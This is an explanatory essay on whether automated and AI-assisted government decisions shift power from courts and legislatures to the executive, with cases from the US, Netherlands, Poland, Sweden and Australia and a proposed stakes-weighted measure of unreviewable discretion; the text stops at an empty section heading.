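# Measuring whether government use of AI shifts power between the executive, the courts and the legislature

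## How power is divided between branches, and why automation might change it

Most democracies divide public power among three branches. The legislature makes laws and decides how to spend public money. The executive, which consists of a president or prime minister and the ministries and agencies below them, carries out the laws. The courts settle disputes about what the laws mean and whether anyone, including the executive, has broken them. Citizens deal with the state mostly through executive agencies such as the tax office, the immigration service or the pension agency. Over several decades, these agencies have handed part of their work to computers, and lately to AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

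Lawyers and political scientists have begun to ask whether automating government decisions changes the balance of power between the branches. Automation might weaken the control that the courts have over the executive through review, and that the legislature has through authorisation, funding and oversight. It might also make the executive easier for both to check.

The division of powers protects people mainly by requiring more than one body to agree. Before the state can punish someone, the legislature must have made the act a crime, and the executive must separately decide to prosecute. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It*, calls this requirement a safeguard of liberty. He also points out that it rests on guesses about how institutions behave. If the executive is lazy or controlled by private interests, its freedom not to act can leave people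 breathing dirty air that the legislature meant to clean up. Checks can therefore do harm, and weakening one is not always a loss.

### The path of a decision

An administrative decision is a decision by a public agency that settles a person's or organisation's rights, duties, benefits or status. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980) gives a similar definition: a measure taken under public authority that directly affects someone's rights, liberties or interests. For example, a US agency makes an administrative decision when it refuses disability benefits to a warehouse worker with a damaged spine.

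The Social Security Administration can lawfully refuse the worker's claim only because Congress gave it the authority to decide. In section 205 of the Social Security Act, which the agency reprints as *Evidence, Procedure, and Certification for Payment*, Congress directs the head of the agency to find the facts and decide each applicant's rights. An official, often in a state agency acting for the federal one, reads the medical evidence and makes the decision.

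Under the same section, a disability decision that goes even partly against the applicant must discuss the evidence and state the reasons in understandable language. *DI 26530.001 General* (2013), an entry in the Social Security Administration's staff manual, instructs officials to keep the notice brief, informal and free of technical language. A worker who is told only that she "does not qualify" has to guess what to dispute, because she doesn't know, for example, that the agency gave no weight to her surgeon's report.

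A claimant who is refused disability benefits has sixty days from receiving the decision to ask for a hearing, but usually she must first ask for a reconsideration. The Social Security Administration's *Disagree with Your Disability Decision?* (2021) describes this as a complete review, including any new evidence she adds, by someone who took no part in the original decision. If that fails, she can go before an administrative law judge, who works within the agency but was not involved in her case, and who can affirm, modify or reverse the refusal. She can then appeal to the agency's Appeals Council and, after that, to a federal district court, according to the Social Security Administration's *Appeal a decision we made*.

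The district court has a narrower job than the administrative law judge. In judicial review, a court examines whether an agency acted lawfully, while an appeal to a tribunal may also reconsider the merits, meaning whether the agency reached the right answer. The administrative law judge hears the worker's case afresh, as a tribunal does in other countries, although many of those tribunals sit outside the agency. The district court works from the written record that the agency files. Under the statute, as quoted in an older case on Justia, it can "affirm, modify or reverse" the decision, but it must accept the agency's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supports them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Social Security Act Review Procedures* explains the phrase as evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate, which is more than a scintilla and less than a preponderance. A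 court may therefore have to uphold the refusal even if it thinks the agency was probably wrong about the worker's spine.

An applicant also cannot skip the stages that come before court review. In *Califano v. Sanders*, a 1977 case summarised in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 77-28c* (1977), a claimant asked the courts to review the agency's refusal to reopen an old claim. The Supreme Court ruled against him because the statute provides for review of a final decision made after a hearing, and the refusal was not such a decision. An applicant who gives up after the first denial letter never reaches a court, even if the denial was unlawful.

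A favourable ruling has no practical effect until the agency carries it out. Courts have no caseworkers and pay no benefits, so the agency has to reopen the file, work out the arrears and send the money. Congress can intervene at any point by amending section 205, cutting or raising the agency's budget, or calling its officials to a hearing to ask why so many refusals fail on appeal.

Each step on this path can be measured. Researchers can check whether a statute authorises what an agency's software actually does, in how many cases a person with the power to decide differently looked at the file, and whether refusal letters name the evidence that decided the case. They can also measure the effective review rate, which is the share of all decisions that an independent body examines, and the share of those that it overturns. After a ruling, they can time how long the agency takes to comply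 and check whether it corrects the same fault for people who never appealed.

Much of the dispute about automation concerns discretion, the room the law leaves an official to choose between lawful outcomes. The Council of Europe describes it as choosing "from among several legally admissible decisions", and *Discretionary power (Administrative)*, a glossary entry from ACA-Europe, the association of Europe's highest administrative courts, includes the choice whether to act at all. Judgement about facts, such as weighing the worker's X-rays against her surgeon's letter, matters to the balance of power in much the same way, though a strict lawyer might not call it discretion. Someone still has to choose between answers on which two careful officials could differ, and the substantial-evidence rule would often protect either choice.

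Discretion is reviewable when an independent court or tribunal can examine how an official used it and set the decision aside. But *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes how American courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law in a particular case, because agencies must ration scarce staff. That reason looks weaker once software can pursue every violation.

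### Automated and AI-assisted decisions

An automated decision is one that a computer system issues with no human judgement in the individual case. For example, a program might check a worker's employment record, find too few years of contributions and post a refusal without anyone opening the file. This would be an automated decision even if the program were forty lines of arithmetic with no AI in it. An AI-assisted decision is one that a human signs while relying on an AI system's score, summary, draft or recommendation. For example, an official might receive nine hundred pages of medical records, read an AI system's two-page summary of them and sign the refusal that the system suggested.

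The American agency has been investing in this kind of assistance. *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for computer upgrades, describes plans to improve a tool for analysing medical language as records grow more complex and staff remain few.

The two categories are harder to separate in practice than on paper. Under the British *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The classification therefore depends on what counts as "meaningful". An official who signs two hundred refusals an hour takes part in each decision but may not be meaningfully involved. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, revised its draft guidance on the subject in March 2026 (*What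 does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). Two months later, in a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. An agency can thus report in good faith that it automates no decisions while its staff approve whatever the software proposes, and any count that relies on agencies' own labels will reflect these inconsistencies.

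### What executive aggrandizement is

Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, uses "executive aggrandizement" for the process by which elected executives weaken the checks on their power one by one, through changes that make it harder for opponents to challenge what they want. In a coup, by contrast, soldiers or other state elites illegally try to oust a sitting executive. In an executive coup, an elected leader stays in office and suddenly suspends the constitution, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Aggrandizement is slower, nobody replaces the executive, and the steps are usually legal. Bermeo defines it by the fact that voters or legislators vote on each change, or a freely elected official lawfully decrees it, so the leader can claim a democratic mandate.

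Turkey is Bermeo's leading example. In 2010 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government won a referendum on about two dozen constitutional amendments, which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that governs the judiciary, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Another law reduced the courts' oversight of the executive without removing any judges, by letting the national intelligence service collect data from any entity in the country with no judicial approval beforehand or review afterwards.

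Bermeo warns that such changes are hard to judge, because established democracies often alter their electoral and media laws and a bad purpose is difficult to prove. Automation makes them even harder to judge, because an agency can buy a claims system without a vote, a decree or a leader who wants to escape the courts. If nobody can effectively contest the system's refusals, the result resembles aggrandizement, although the process fits Bermeo's definition poorly. An investigator who looks only for hostile intent or new laws will miss such cases.

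An executive can work faster without weakening the checks on it. If the agency once took eight months to decide the worker's claim and now takes eight days, with the same quality of reasons and the same route to a judge, no check has weakened and she is better off. An agency could also escape all court review and still fail to pay pensions on time. Mechanick (2026), in *The first two eras of administrative procedure*, calls it a misapprehension that a less constrained executive is always a more powerful one.

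### The argument that AI favours the executive

Legal scholars connected with the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, make the clearest case that AI will shift power between the branches. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) start from the hypothesis that further advances in AI will probably empower the executive at the expense of the other branches, "absent specific countervailing policy measures".

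They argue this partly because the executive has a single chain of command. A president can order agencies to adopt a system and set its goal, whereas Congress is hundreds of people who disagree, often by design. They also see AI as a centralising technology, since data centres and the files that make up a trained model are easier to control than the skills of millions of employees. The executive also has far more tasks than a legislature or a court, and so more places to use AI. They add that an agency using AI may act so quickly that it finishes before a judge can order it to stop. Injured people would then have to seek a remedy afterwards, which is harder to win against the federal government and may come too late to help. Finally, they expect that AI systems, unlike human officials, will by default neither resist an unlawful order nor leak word of it, and that outsiders may struggle to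 trace some of what these systems do back to the government.

Rozenshtein's earlier lecture lists more developments, including emergency powers, automated enforcement, mass persuasion and secret military systems. Rozenshtein distinguishes most of these, which would expand what a president can do, from AI that carries the president's preferences into every office, which would tighten the president's control over how officials act.

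Caputo argues instead that AI could make government easier to check by letting courts, Congress and the public query huge technical records at much lower cost.

O'Keefe and colleagues present their argument as a hypothesis, based on the structure of American government. They acknowledge that the best AI systems have not yet transformed how the executive works, and say that an executive strengthened by AI is not inherently a problem. Their point about unity also applies less well to parliamentary systems, where the government normally commands a majority in the legislature already, leaving less of a gap between the two for AI to widen.

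Testing the hypothesis requires a definition of a shift of power. A workable one is a change in what one branch can do without another's consent or correction. Recent US Supreme Court rulings unrelated to AI provide clear examples. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. This shifted power towards the executive, because presidents can now remove officials whom Congress had meant to shield. By contrast, the Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire, could keep her job while the lower courts dealt with her case, which meant that the president's decision could still be corrected (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). In 2024, in *Loper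 Bright*, the Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the law, which moved power from the executive to the judges.

By this standard, some of the reasons that O'Keefe and colleagues give matter more than others. Speed matters directly, because a court order corrects less if it arrives after the damage is done. Unity matters to the extent that it lets a president do without someone whose agreement was once necessary. The number of tasks matters least, because more executive output is not by itself a shift in power.

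Automation can shift power towards the executive if the checks on an agency do not grow with the agency's capacity. Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 claims a year and independent judges review 10,000 of those refusals. Automation then doubles the refusals to 200,000, but the same number of judges can still review only 10,000. The review rate falls from 10 per cent to 5 per cent without any change in the law, and the number of unreviewed refusals rises from 90,000 to 190,000. If the number of judges had also doubled, the agency would have been busier but no less closely checked. The review rate can also fall because the agency makes fewer mistakes and people have less reason to appeal, so a fall does not by itself show that power has shifted.

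## Counting the decisions that leave reviewable human discretion

The effective review rate gives every unreviewed decision the same weight. But a missed review matters more when someone made a choice that a judge might have found unlawful than when the outcome simply followed from a date of birth. To measure a shift of power, researchers therefore need to trace what happens to discretion when an agency automates its work, and then count the decisions in which discretion has moved beyond review by any court or tribunal.

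### How discretion moves from caseworkers to designers

When an agency automates a judgement, a person still makes it, but earlier, in general terms, and for thousands of cases at once. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced this change in two Dutch agencies, one that paid student grants and one that collected traffic fines.

The grants office began as what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called a street-level bureaucracy, in which officials deal with citizens directly and have wide discretion. Officials judged whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough, and decided how much to pay. They knew many of the students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on. They could also be arbitrary. A girl might receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by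 car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford to study.

The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first only to store records and print letters. Printing letters from templates required a fixed set of outcomes, which in turn required the same facts about every student, so each step the agency automated forced it to standardise the step before. By the early 1980s officials could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, staff typed in the forms and the computer made the decision. A person looked at the application only if the student objected. Later, students began to enter their own data, the agency linked its computers to those of the tax office, and data-entry jobs began to disappear too.

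Bovens and Zouridis call the result a system-level bureaucracy. Its key staff are the software designers, lawyers and IT experts who turn a statute into code. They decide what a vague term means, which definition of income to use and which databases to connect. Caseworkers used to make these choices, and one who misread "income" harmed only the students whose files she handled. The same mistake by a designer can harm students across the country.

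This kind of automation suited laws with an if–then structure and agencies with huge numbers of similar cases. Laws that list the interests an official must weigh were much harder to code. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later extended the argument to organisations that use data science to decide where to send resources and when to intervene. In such systems, much of the discretion lies in a threshold. Suppose a benefits agency investigates every claim with a risk score above 70. Lowering the threshold to 60 might double investigations without any change in the law.

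With a language model, some of the discretion passes to whoever writes the prompt, the instructions the model receives with each file. A prompt that asks for "any inconsistency between the claimant's account and her medical records" will make a forgetful claimant look worse than a prompt that asks what supports her claim. But a prompt doesn't settle each outcome in advance, as a decision tree does. Part of the judgement happens inside a model that a supplier trained, and even the person who wrote the prompt may not know how the model will weigh a surgeon's letter against an X-ray.

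### When automation puts discretion beyond review

Whether the courts lose anything depends on whether there was any discretion to move, and on where it went.

Some decisions never involved discretion. If a worker has seven of the ten years of contributions she needs, a program now rejects her claim, as an official would have had to. The program may misread her record, and she can contest that, but automating the check has not removed any discretion that a judge could have reviewed.

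In other cases the agency turns discretion into a rule that people can see and challenge. When the designers of the Dutch grants system translated the law on students' travel expenses into code, they chose one interpretation, which the administrative court rejected. Review may work better when the rule is coded, because one ruling can correct every case that depends on it, provided the agency then changes the code.

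Dutch speeding fines are harder to classify. Before 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing, and a judge had to assess the case before the state could punish anyone who refused to pay. A new system then moved these offences into administrative law. Cameras photographed the number plate and computers sent out a fixed fine. The driver could still appeal to the prosecutor, but a missing sign no longer reduced the fine, because the law didn't allow it. Drivers lost the benefit of an official's judgement, and judges lost their routine role in the process. But a published law made the change, and police officers and prosecutors lost discretion too, so it's hard to call this a gain for the executive at the expense of the legislature.

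Discretion escapes review when an agency builds it into software settings that outsiders cannot see. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a study of the scheme, describes how profiling replaced access rules for legally defined groups with a selection mechanism "hidden in the algorithm". According to the study, unknown experts designed this mechanism and officials kept its workings secret. Unemployed people could learn their profile but not which answers had determined it, so they could hardly argue that the points for one of those answers were unlawful.

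An appeal can succeed even when the software's setting is secret, because a tribunal that hears the case afresh can reach its own conclusion without knowing how the software produced the original decision. But this helps only the person who appealed, and the agency can go on applying the same setting to everyone else.

It can also be unclear whether a setting counts as a rule. In the United States, an agency that wants to make a binding rule must generally publish a proposal and invite comments, but it can issue and revise guidance to its own staff with far fewer procedural steps. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether an algorithm that binds the officials who decide unemployment claims is a rule or guidance, and finds that the law is not yet clear. If courts treat such algorithms as guidance, agencies can change them without telling the public.

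### Decisions that courts do not recognise or will not review

A person can also lose the chance of review because the law doesn't treat what happened to her as a decision. This nearly happened in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. In December 2014 he received a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, described as including interest, by the end of January. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The office later told him that he still owed most of the interest.

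The official in charge of the case had typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the computer had produced and sent the letter without his reading it. He testified that he had never decided to cancel the interest and had wrongly believed he lacked the authority to do so. All three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. But two held that a decision needs both a conclusion in somebody's mind and an outward act that expresses it. Nobody had reached a conclusion on the interest, so there was no decision, and the tax office was free to depart from the letter later.

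Justice Kerr dissented. He warned that officials could now disown a letter by testifying that they had meant something else, and he argued that the legal concept of a decision must keep up with how agencies make decisions. The majority replied that such a mix-up was "unlikely to arise very often". Kerr doubted this, given how much officials and automated systems now depend on each other. The High Court, Australia's highest court, declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018).

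*Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins 2018) uses the case to ask whether traditional administrative law still fits the digital age. The ruling is narrower. Pintarich wanted to hold the office to a favourable letter, and he could still ask a court to review the later decision that went against him. The majority also accepted that its definition might not suit every legal issue, and it put little weight on earlier cases about which decisions courts can review. The worry is that the reasoning could extend to claims that a computer refuses with no human involvement. Nobody would have reached a conclusion, so on a strict reading there would be no decision to review. Some statutes avoid the problem by providing that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision.

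The gap in American courts' review is different, and concerns decisions not to act. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for a purpose it had never approved. The agency refused, and the Court held that judges should presume that they cannot review such refusals. Rozenshtein's lecture emphasises one of the Court's reasons, the scarcity of staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion* explains two others, that a court can at least check whether an agency exceeded its powers when the agency does act, and that a refusal to act resembles a prosecutor's decision not to charge someone. Congress can overcome the presumption by writing enforcement guidelines into the statute.

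It isn't clear how far the rule reaches. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025) points out that the Supreme Court has called the power to choose whom to prosecute "absolute" but has also suggested that agencies may not abandon enforcement altogether. This uncertainty matters for automation because software that selects cases mostly produces decisions to leave people alone. If a tax office receives a million returns and its software picks ten thousand for audit, the software also produces 990,000 decisions not to audit. Nobody is notified of those decisions, and most of the people concerned are glad of them. But if the software systematically overlooks one industry, competitors and the public are harmed and may have no way to challenge it in court. Haim, borrowing a phrase from other scholars, warns that enforcement priorities will become "algorithmic grey holes".

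However, these choices were already largely beyond judicial review when humans made them, so automating them takes little power from the courts. It may still strengthen agency leaders, who can set one list of priorities where hundreds of inspectors used to follow their own.

### What the Swedish auditors counted

The most obvious statistic is the automated share, the proportion of an agency's decisions that computers make without human involvement. Sweden has unusually good figures for it. For the Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), thirteen agencies reported making 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019, none of which involved AI. Of these, 137 million went through processes with some automation, and computers alone made 121 million, or 82 per cent of the total.

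These figures predate the spread of large language models, so they are a poor guide to what Swedish agencies do today. But they show that mass automation doesn't depend on AI. Swedish agencies had been automating decisions since the 1970s.

The auditors didn't count how many of the 82 per cent of decisions now automated had once involved an official carefully weighing the circumstances. The figure would be alarming if all of them had, but much of the work in the three services the auditors examined closely (parental benefit, individual income tax and learner's permits for drivers) consists of applying fixed rules to standard information. Automation had also made treatment somewhat more equal, because every case now went through the same automatic checks. A high automated share doesn't prove that review has been lost, since a person can have a full right of appeal against a decision that no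 human made.

The audit also found that the agencies rarely checked whether their fully automated decisions were correct, and that some lacked clear documentation of how the system had reached them. A reviewer who can't tell how a program treated a case will struggle to find the choice that went wrong. The 121 million decisions came from 112 processes, an average of more than a million each, so a single mistaken interpretation could affect as many people as live in a large city. Swedes can't count on the courts to find such mistakes either. Legal researchers who studied the region for the Nordic Council of Ministers noticed that courts were "primarily absent" from the control of digital administration, and that ombudsmen, independent officials who investigate complaints, were taking the lead.

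The Swedish National Audit Office's *Determining the SGI* (2026) shows how a routine process can hide an important choice. It examines how the social insurance agency works out the income figure on which sick pay and parental benefit depend. The agency makes about nine million of these decisions a year. In about 7.5 million of them, it reuses an earlier figure with only limited checks, and the results are less accurate when the figure is older. Applicants often confirm old information even when their income has changed. The audit office's *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions* estimates that this leads to underpayment in about 40,000 cases a year.

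The 2026 audit doesn't report what share of these decisions was automated, so it can't be used to update the 82 per cent figure. The 40,000 underpayments are also a small fraction of the nine million decisions, most of which reflect people's real incomes. But somebody chose how old an income figure could be before the agency checked it, and that choice costs some parents money. A mother who confirmed her old salary has received a payment rather than a refusal, so she may never suspect that it's too small. Even if she appeals, she'll probably dispute the income figure in her case, not the agency's policy on checking. The auditors found it unclear which department was responsible for the whole process.

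### What the US inventory counts and omits

The US government's inventory of federal AI uses, last updated on 14 April 2026, lists 3,611 uses, 445 of them high-impact. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the high-impact uses.

A "use" can range from a research tool to a system that helps decide asylum claims. The high-impact uses at Veterans Affairs include a voice assistant for its call centre and software that detects unusual behaviour on its computer network. Neither appears to make administrative decisions. Not all 3,611 uses are in operation, because agencies also list those they are planning, testing or have abandoned. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number deployed or piloted at 1,818. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case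 Inventory*, an independent reconstruction from the government's data file, finds only 1,040 deployed and 440 in pilots. The difference of 338 equals the number of entries that AI Analytics places in none of its listed development stages, so the higher figure probably includes uses whose stage the agencies did not state.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. GovExec reports that the total more than doubled in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) calculates a rise of 69 per cent from a larger total for 2024. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but the agency told the news site FedScoop that this came mainly from changes in reporting rather than greater use (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

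The larger problem is that agencies don't have to report how many decisions and people an AI system affects, how much money is at stake or how often officials reject its advice. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lists every question on the reporting form. Agencies must describe what each system produces, who built it and whether it handles personal data, but the form has no field for any of the missing information. The Social Security Administration could report one system that ranks a few hundred files and another that summarises evidence for every disability claim in the country, and each would count as one use.

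The inventory may not list some of the most relevant uses individually. It leaves out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and most basic research, and according to Brookings it also misses the AI work of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. Agencies can report common commercial tools together, including those that summarise long reports or write first drafts, unless they consider a particular use high-impact. The inventory may therefore not show that an official relies on a chatbot's summary of a claimant's file.

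Much therefore depends on what counts as high-impact. The Biden administration required extra information about systems that "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. The Trump administration's test is whether the system's output is the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings found that agencies downgraded 32 uses between 2024 and 2025, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of these cases, the agencies explained that the system was not the principal basis. Agencies also decided that 110 uses they had presumed to be high-impact were not. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. The present test makes it easy for an agency to argue that human judgement must be the principal basis because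 a human signs the decision, even if that person almost always agrees with the software.

The form asks whether people affected by a deployed high-impact use can appeal. AI Analytics counts only 16 of the 445 with an established appeal process and 317 with no answer. Many of the blanks may belong to systems that aren't yet running, because the question applies only to systems in full operation. The Brookings figure is better evidence because it covers only deployed systems, more than 85 per cent of which lack some of the required information about risks. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, see in the inventory many "disturbing-seeming" plans to hand sensitive functions to AI. They may be right, but the inventory can't show how much is being handed over.

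Sweden's count of automated decisions does not identify which of them involved discretion, and the United States counts AI systems without recording how many decisions they affect. An American-style inventory of the same Swedish agencies would have included none of their 121 million automated decisions, because none of those decisions used AI.

### How often officials overrule the software

Where an official still signs the decision, the natural measure of discretion is the override rate, the share of cases in which the official departs from the system's recommendation. A rate close to zero suggests that the official's approval has become a formality, as with the Dutch grant officers and their button.

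A low override rate might also mean that the system is good. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and officials catch 28 of them while rejecting two that were right. Those officials are doing their job well. If 200 recommendations are wrong and officials make the same 30 changes, 172 errors get through, but the override rate is still 3 per cent. Telling these situations apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. For example, a second official could decide a random sample of cases without seeing the computer's advice, or reviewers could plant files with known errors. The share of wrong recommendations that officials correct is a much better sign of human judgement than the override rate alone.

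Poland's system for profiling the unemployed shows that staff may have little discretion even when they can override a result. A clerk interviewed each person using questions shown on a computer screen. Each piece of information received a score from 0 to 8, and the total determined the person's profile, according to GISWatch, an annual review of digital rights. An account published by HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, notes that the question about the main obstacle to finding work sounded open but had 22 fixed answers. The system put 2 per cent of people in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

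Suppose a woman's main obstacles were caring for a sick father and having no bus to the nearest town. The clerk had to pick one answer from the list before the software calculated her profile. An override rate measures only how often clerks change the final profile, so it misses the judgement that the form had already excluded. It can also miss resistance, because a clerk who wanted a different result could choose a different answer and get the desired recommendation without an override appearing in the records.

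A low override rate can also reflect working conditions rather than too much trust in the software. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same Polish system, argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental habits that lead people to rely on software and neglected their working conditions. It finds that policy and organisation also affect whether caseworkers can oversee a system. If a clerk has eight minutes for each interview and must justify every change to a manager, she may let a profile stand even though she knows it's bad. An agency could raise its override rate by giving her more time, without changing the software.

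### A measure weighted by stakes

A better measure would count only the decisions that combine discretion, automation and the absence of any challenge, and would give more weight to those that matter more to people. For each decision *i*, let *w* be a weight for what is at stake. Let *d* be 1 if the decision involves discretion, *a* be 1 if it is automated, and *c* be 1 if no independent body can examine the choice and set it aside. Each is otherwise 0. The share of decisions that have left reviewable human discretion is then

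S = Σ(wᵢ × dᵢ × aᵢ × cᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ

Researchers have to determine the value of *d* from the statute, not the software. Once a designer has coded a choice, the program allows only one outcome, so a researcher who looked only at the program would conclude that there had never been any discretion. Two lawyers could independently classify a random sample of decisions and publish how often they disagreed.

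AI-assisted decisions are harder to classify because a human signs them. An agency could calculate S twice, once for automated decisions alone and once after adding AI-assisted decisions from systems where officials missed most of the planted errors. The count should also include decisions not to act, although these are difficult to list.

The weights will always be open to argument. Money is the simplest basis, but a thousand dollars means more to a pensioner than to a company, and no sum equals a month in detention. Researchers would do best to publish the result under several sets of weights.

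Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, as follows.

| Kind of decision | Number | Weight each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks with no discretion | 80,000 | 1 | 80,000 |
| Automated awards under a published rule that a tribunal can overturn | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 |
| Automated refusals based on a secret risk threshold, with no route to challenge it | 3,000 | 20 | 60,000 |
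| Decisions by officials, open to appeal | 2,000 | 20 | 40,000 |

The agency automates 98 per cent of its decisions, so it looks as if it has escaped control almost entirely. The problem looks trivial if we count only the decisions that are discretionary, automated and closed to challenge, which make up 3 per cent of the total. Weighting decisions by their stakes raises that share to 25 per cent (60,000 out of 240,000). If the right weight for the secret refusals is only 10, the share falls to about 14 per cent.

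The agency should also calculate the share of discretionary decisions that were closed to challenge before it automated anything. If its officials used to make the same 3,000 refusals under an equally secret policy nobody could contest, S has risen from zero to 25 per cent but the courts have lost nothing. If people could once take those refusals to a tribunal, the whole 25 per cent is a loss of review. The agency could reverse that loss by publishing the threshold and letting a tribunal set it aside, while keeping the automated share at 98 per cent.

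## Measuring whether agencies still give real reasons

A tribunal can strike down a secret risk threshold only after someone reveals that it exists. Judges have a similar problem with every agency decision. They don't see it being made, so they rely on reason-giving, an agency's duty or practice of stating the facts, rule and reasoning behind a decision. In the disabled worker's case, for example, the district court checks the agency's explanation against the file. If agencies start giving explanations that have little to do with how they decided, courts can lose much of their control over the executive even while hearing as many cases as before.

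### What courts do with an agency's reasons

US courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The commission relied on principles of fairness that it thought earlier court rulings had established, but the Supreme Court read those rulings differently. The commission's lawyers also had a better argument, based on its experience with reorganisations, but the Court refused to uphold the decision on that ground because the commission hadn't relied on it.

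The same rule protects the disabled worker. If an administrative law judge rejects her surgeon's letter because it is unsigned, the government's lawyers can't defend the refusal in court by pointing out that the letter is also ten years old.

*Chenery* gives courts less power than it may seem to, because a court can often make an agency reconsider a decision without being able to change the result. When the case went back, the commission reached the same result, cited its experience as the reason, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. Reconsideration is still useful, because an agency that has to write down an honest reason for its decision may find that it has none.

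*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) sets the standard for an agency's reasons, which lawyers call reasoned decision-making. The agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice, but judges need not agree with that choice. In this case, regulators had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because they had come to doubt that the automatic belts would save many lives. The Supreme Court held that they had acted arbitrarily because they had never considered requiring airbags alone.

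The reasons must also be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary had said publicly that a citizenship question on the census would help the government enforce voting rights. Internal documents suggested that he had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court called the explanation contrived and sent the decision back to his department.

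EU law takes a similar position. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the Union's own administration to give reasons for its decisions. The reasons must be clear enough for the person affected to see why she lost and for a court to review the decision. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), a dispute over a recruitment competition, the Court of Justice held that an institution must in principle give its reasons together with the decision, and that it can't make up for giving none by explaining itself after the person has sued.

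### How automation weakens reasons

Some automated systems give no reasons. A program may record that it refused a claim without recording which check the claim failed, as with the Swedish agencies that couldn't document how their systems had reached decisions. This failure is the easiest to detect, and courts can respond by sending the unexplained decision back to the agency.

More often the person receives a template. A template can be a good reason. If a worker has too few years of contributions, one standard sentence giving the years required and the years contributed explains the decision. But templates are a problem when the decision required judgement. "We considered all the evidence and found that you can do other work" could appear in any disability file, so a judge can't learn from it why this particular claim was refused. Applicants have made this complaint about Canadian visa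 refusals.

An agency can also give a risk score instead of a reason. "Your score was 74 and the limit is 70" is true, precise and specific to the claimant, but it is as hard to dispute as the Polish job centres' profiles. A judge can't apply *State Farm* to it either, because it doesn't explain how the facts led to the score and so to the agency's choice.

A language model creates a harder problem when an agency uses it to write reasons after the outcome is fixed. An official might refuse the disabled worker's claim after a glance at the file, then ask a model to draft the explanation. The model might pick out the mildest X-ray, a remark that she walks her dog, and a gap in her treatment. Every sentence in the letter may be accurate, but the model could have written an equally good letter defending an approval.

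*Chenery* stops lawyers from supplying a new reason once the case is in court, but it doesn't catch a reason that a model supplies seconds after the decision, before the letter goes out. As far as the judge can tell, that is the reason the agency gave at the time.

A long, detailed decision letter used to be decent evidence that somebody had spent an hour on the file, because there was hardly any other way to produce one. An official can now produce such a letter with a language model and almost no effort. Measures that count words or citations to the evidence therefore stop tracking quality just when they show the greatest improvement. An honest official can use the same model to explain a real decision more clearly, so this is no reason to ban the tools.

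### The humanities grants case

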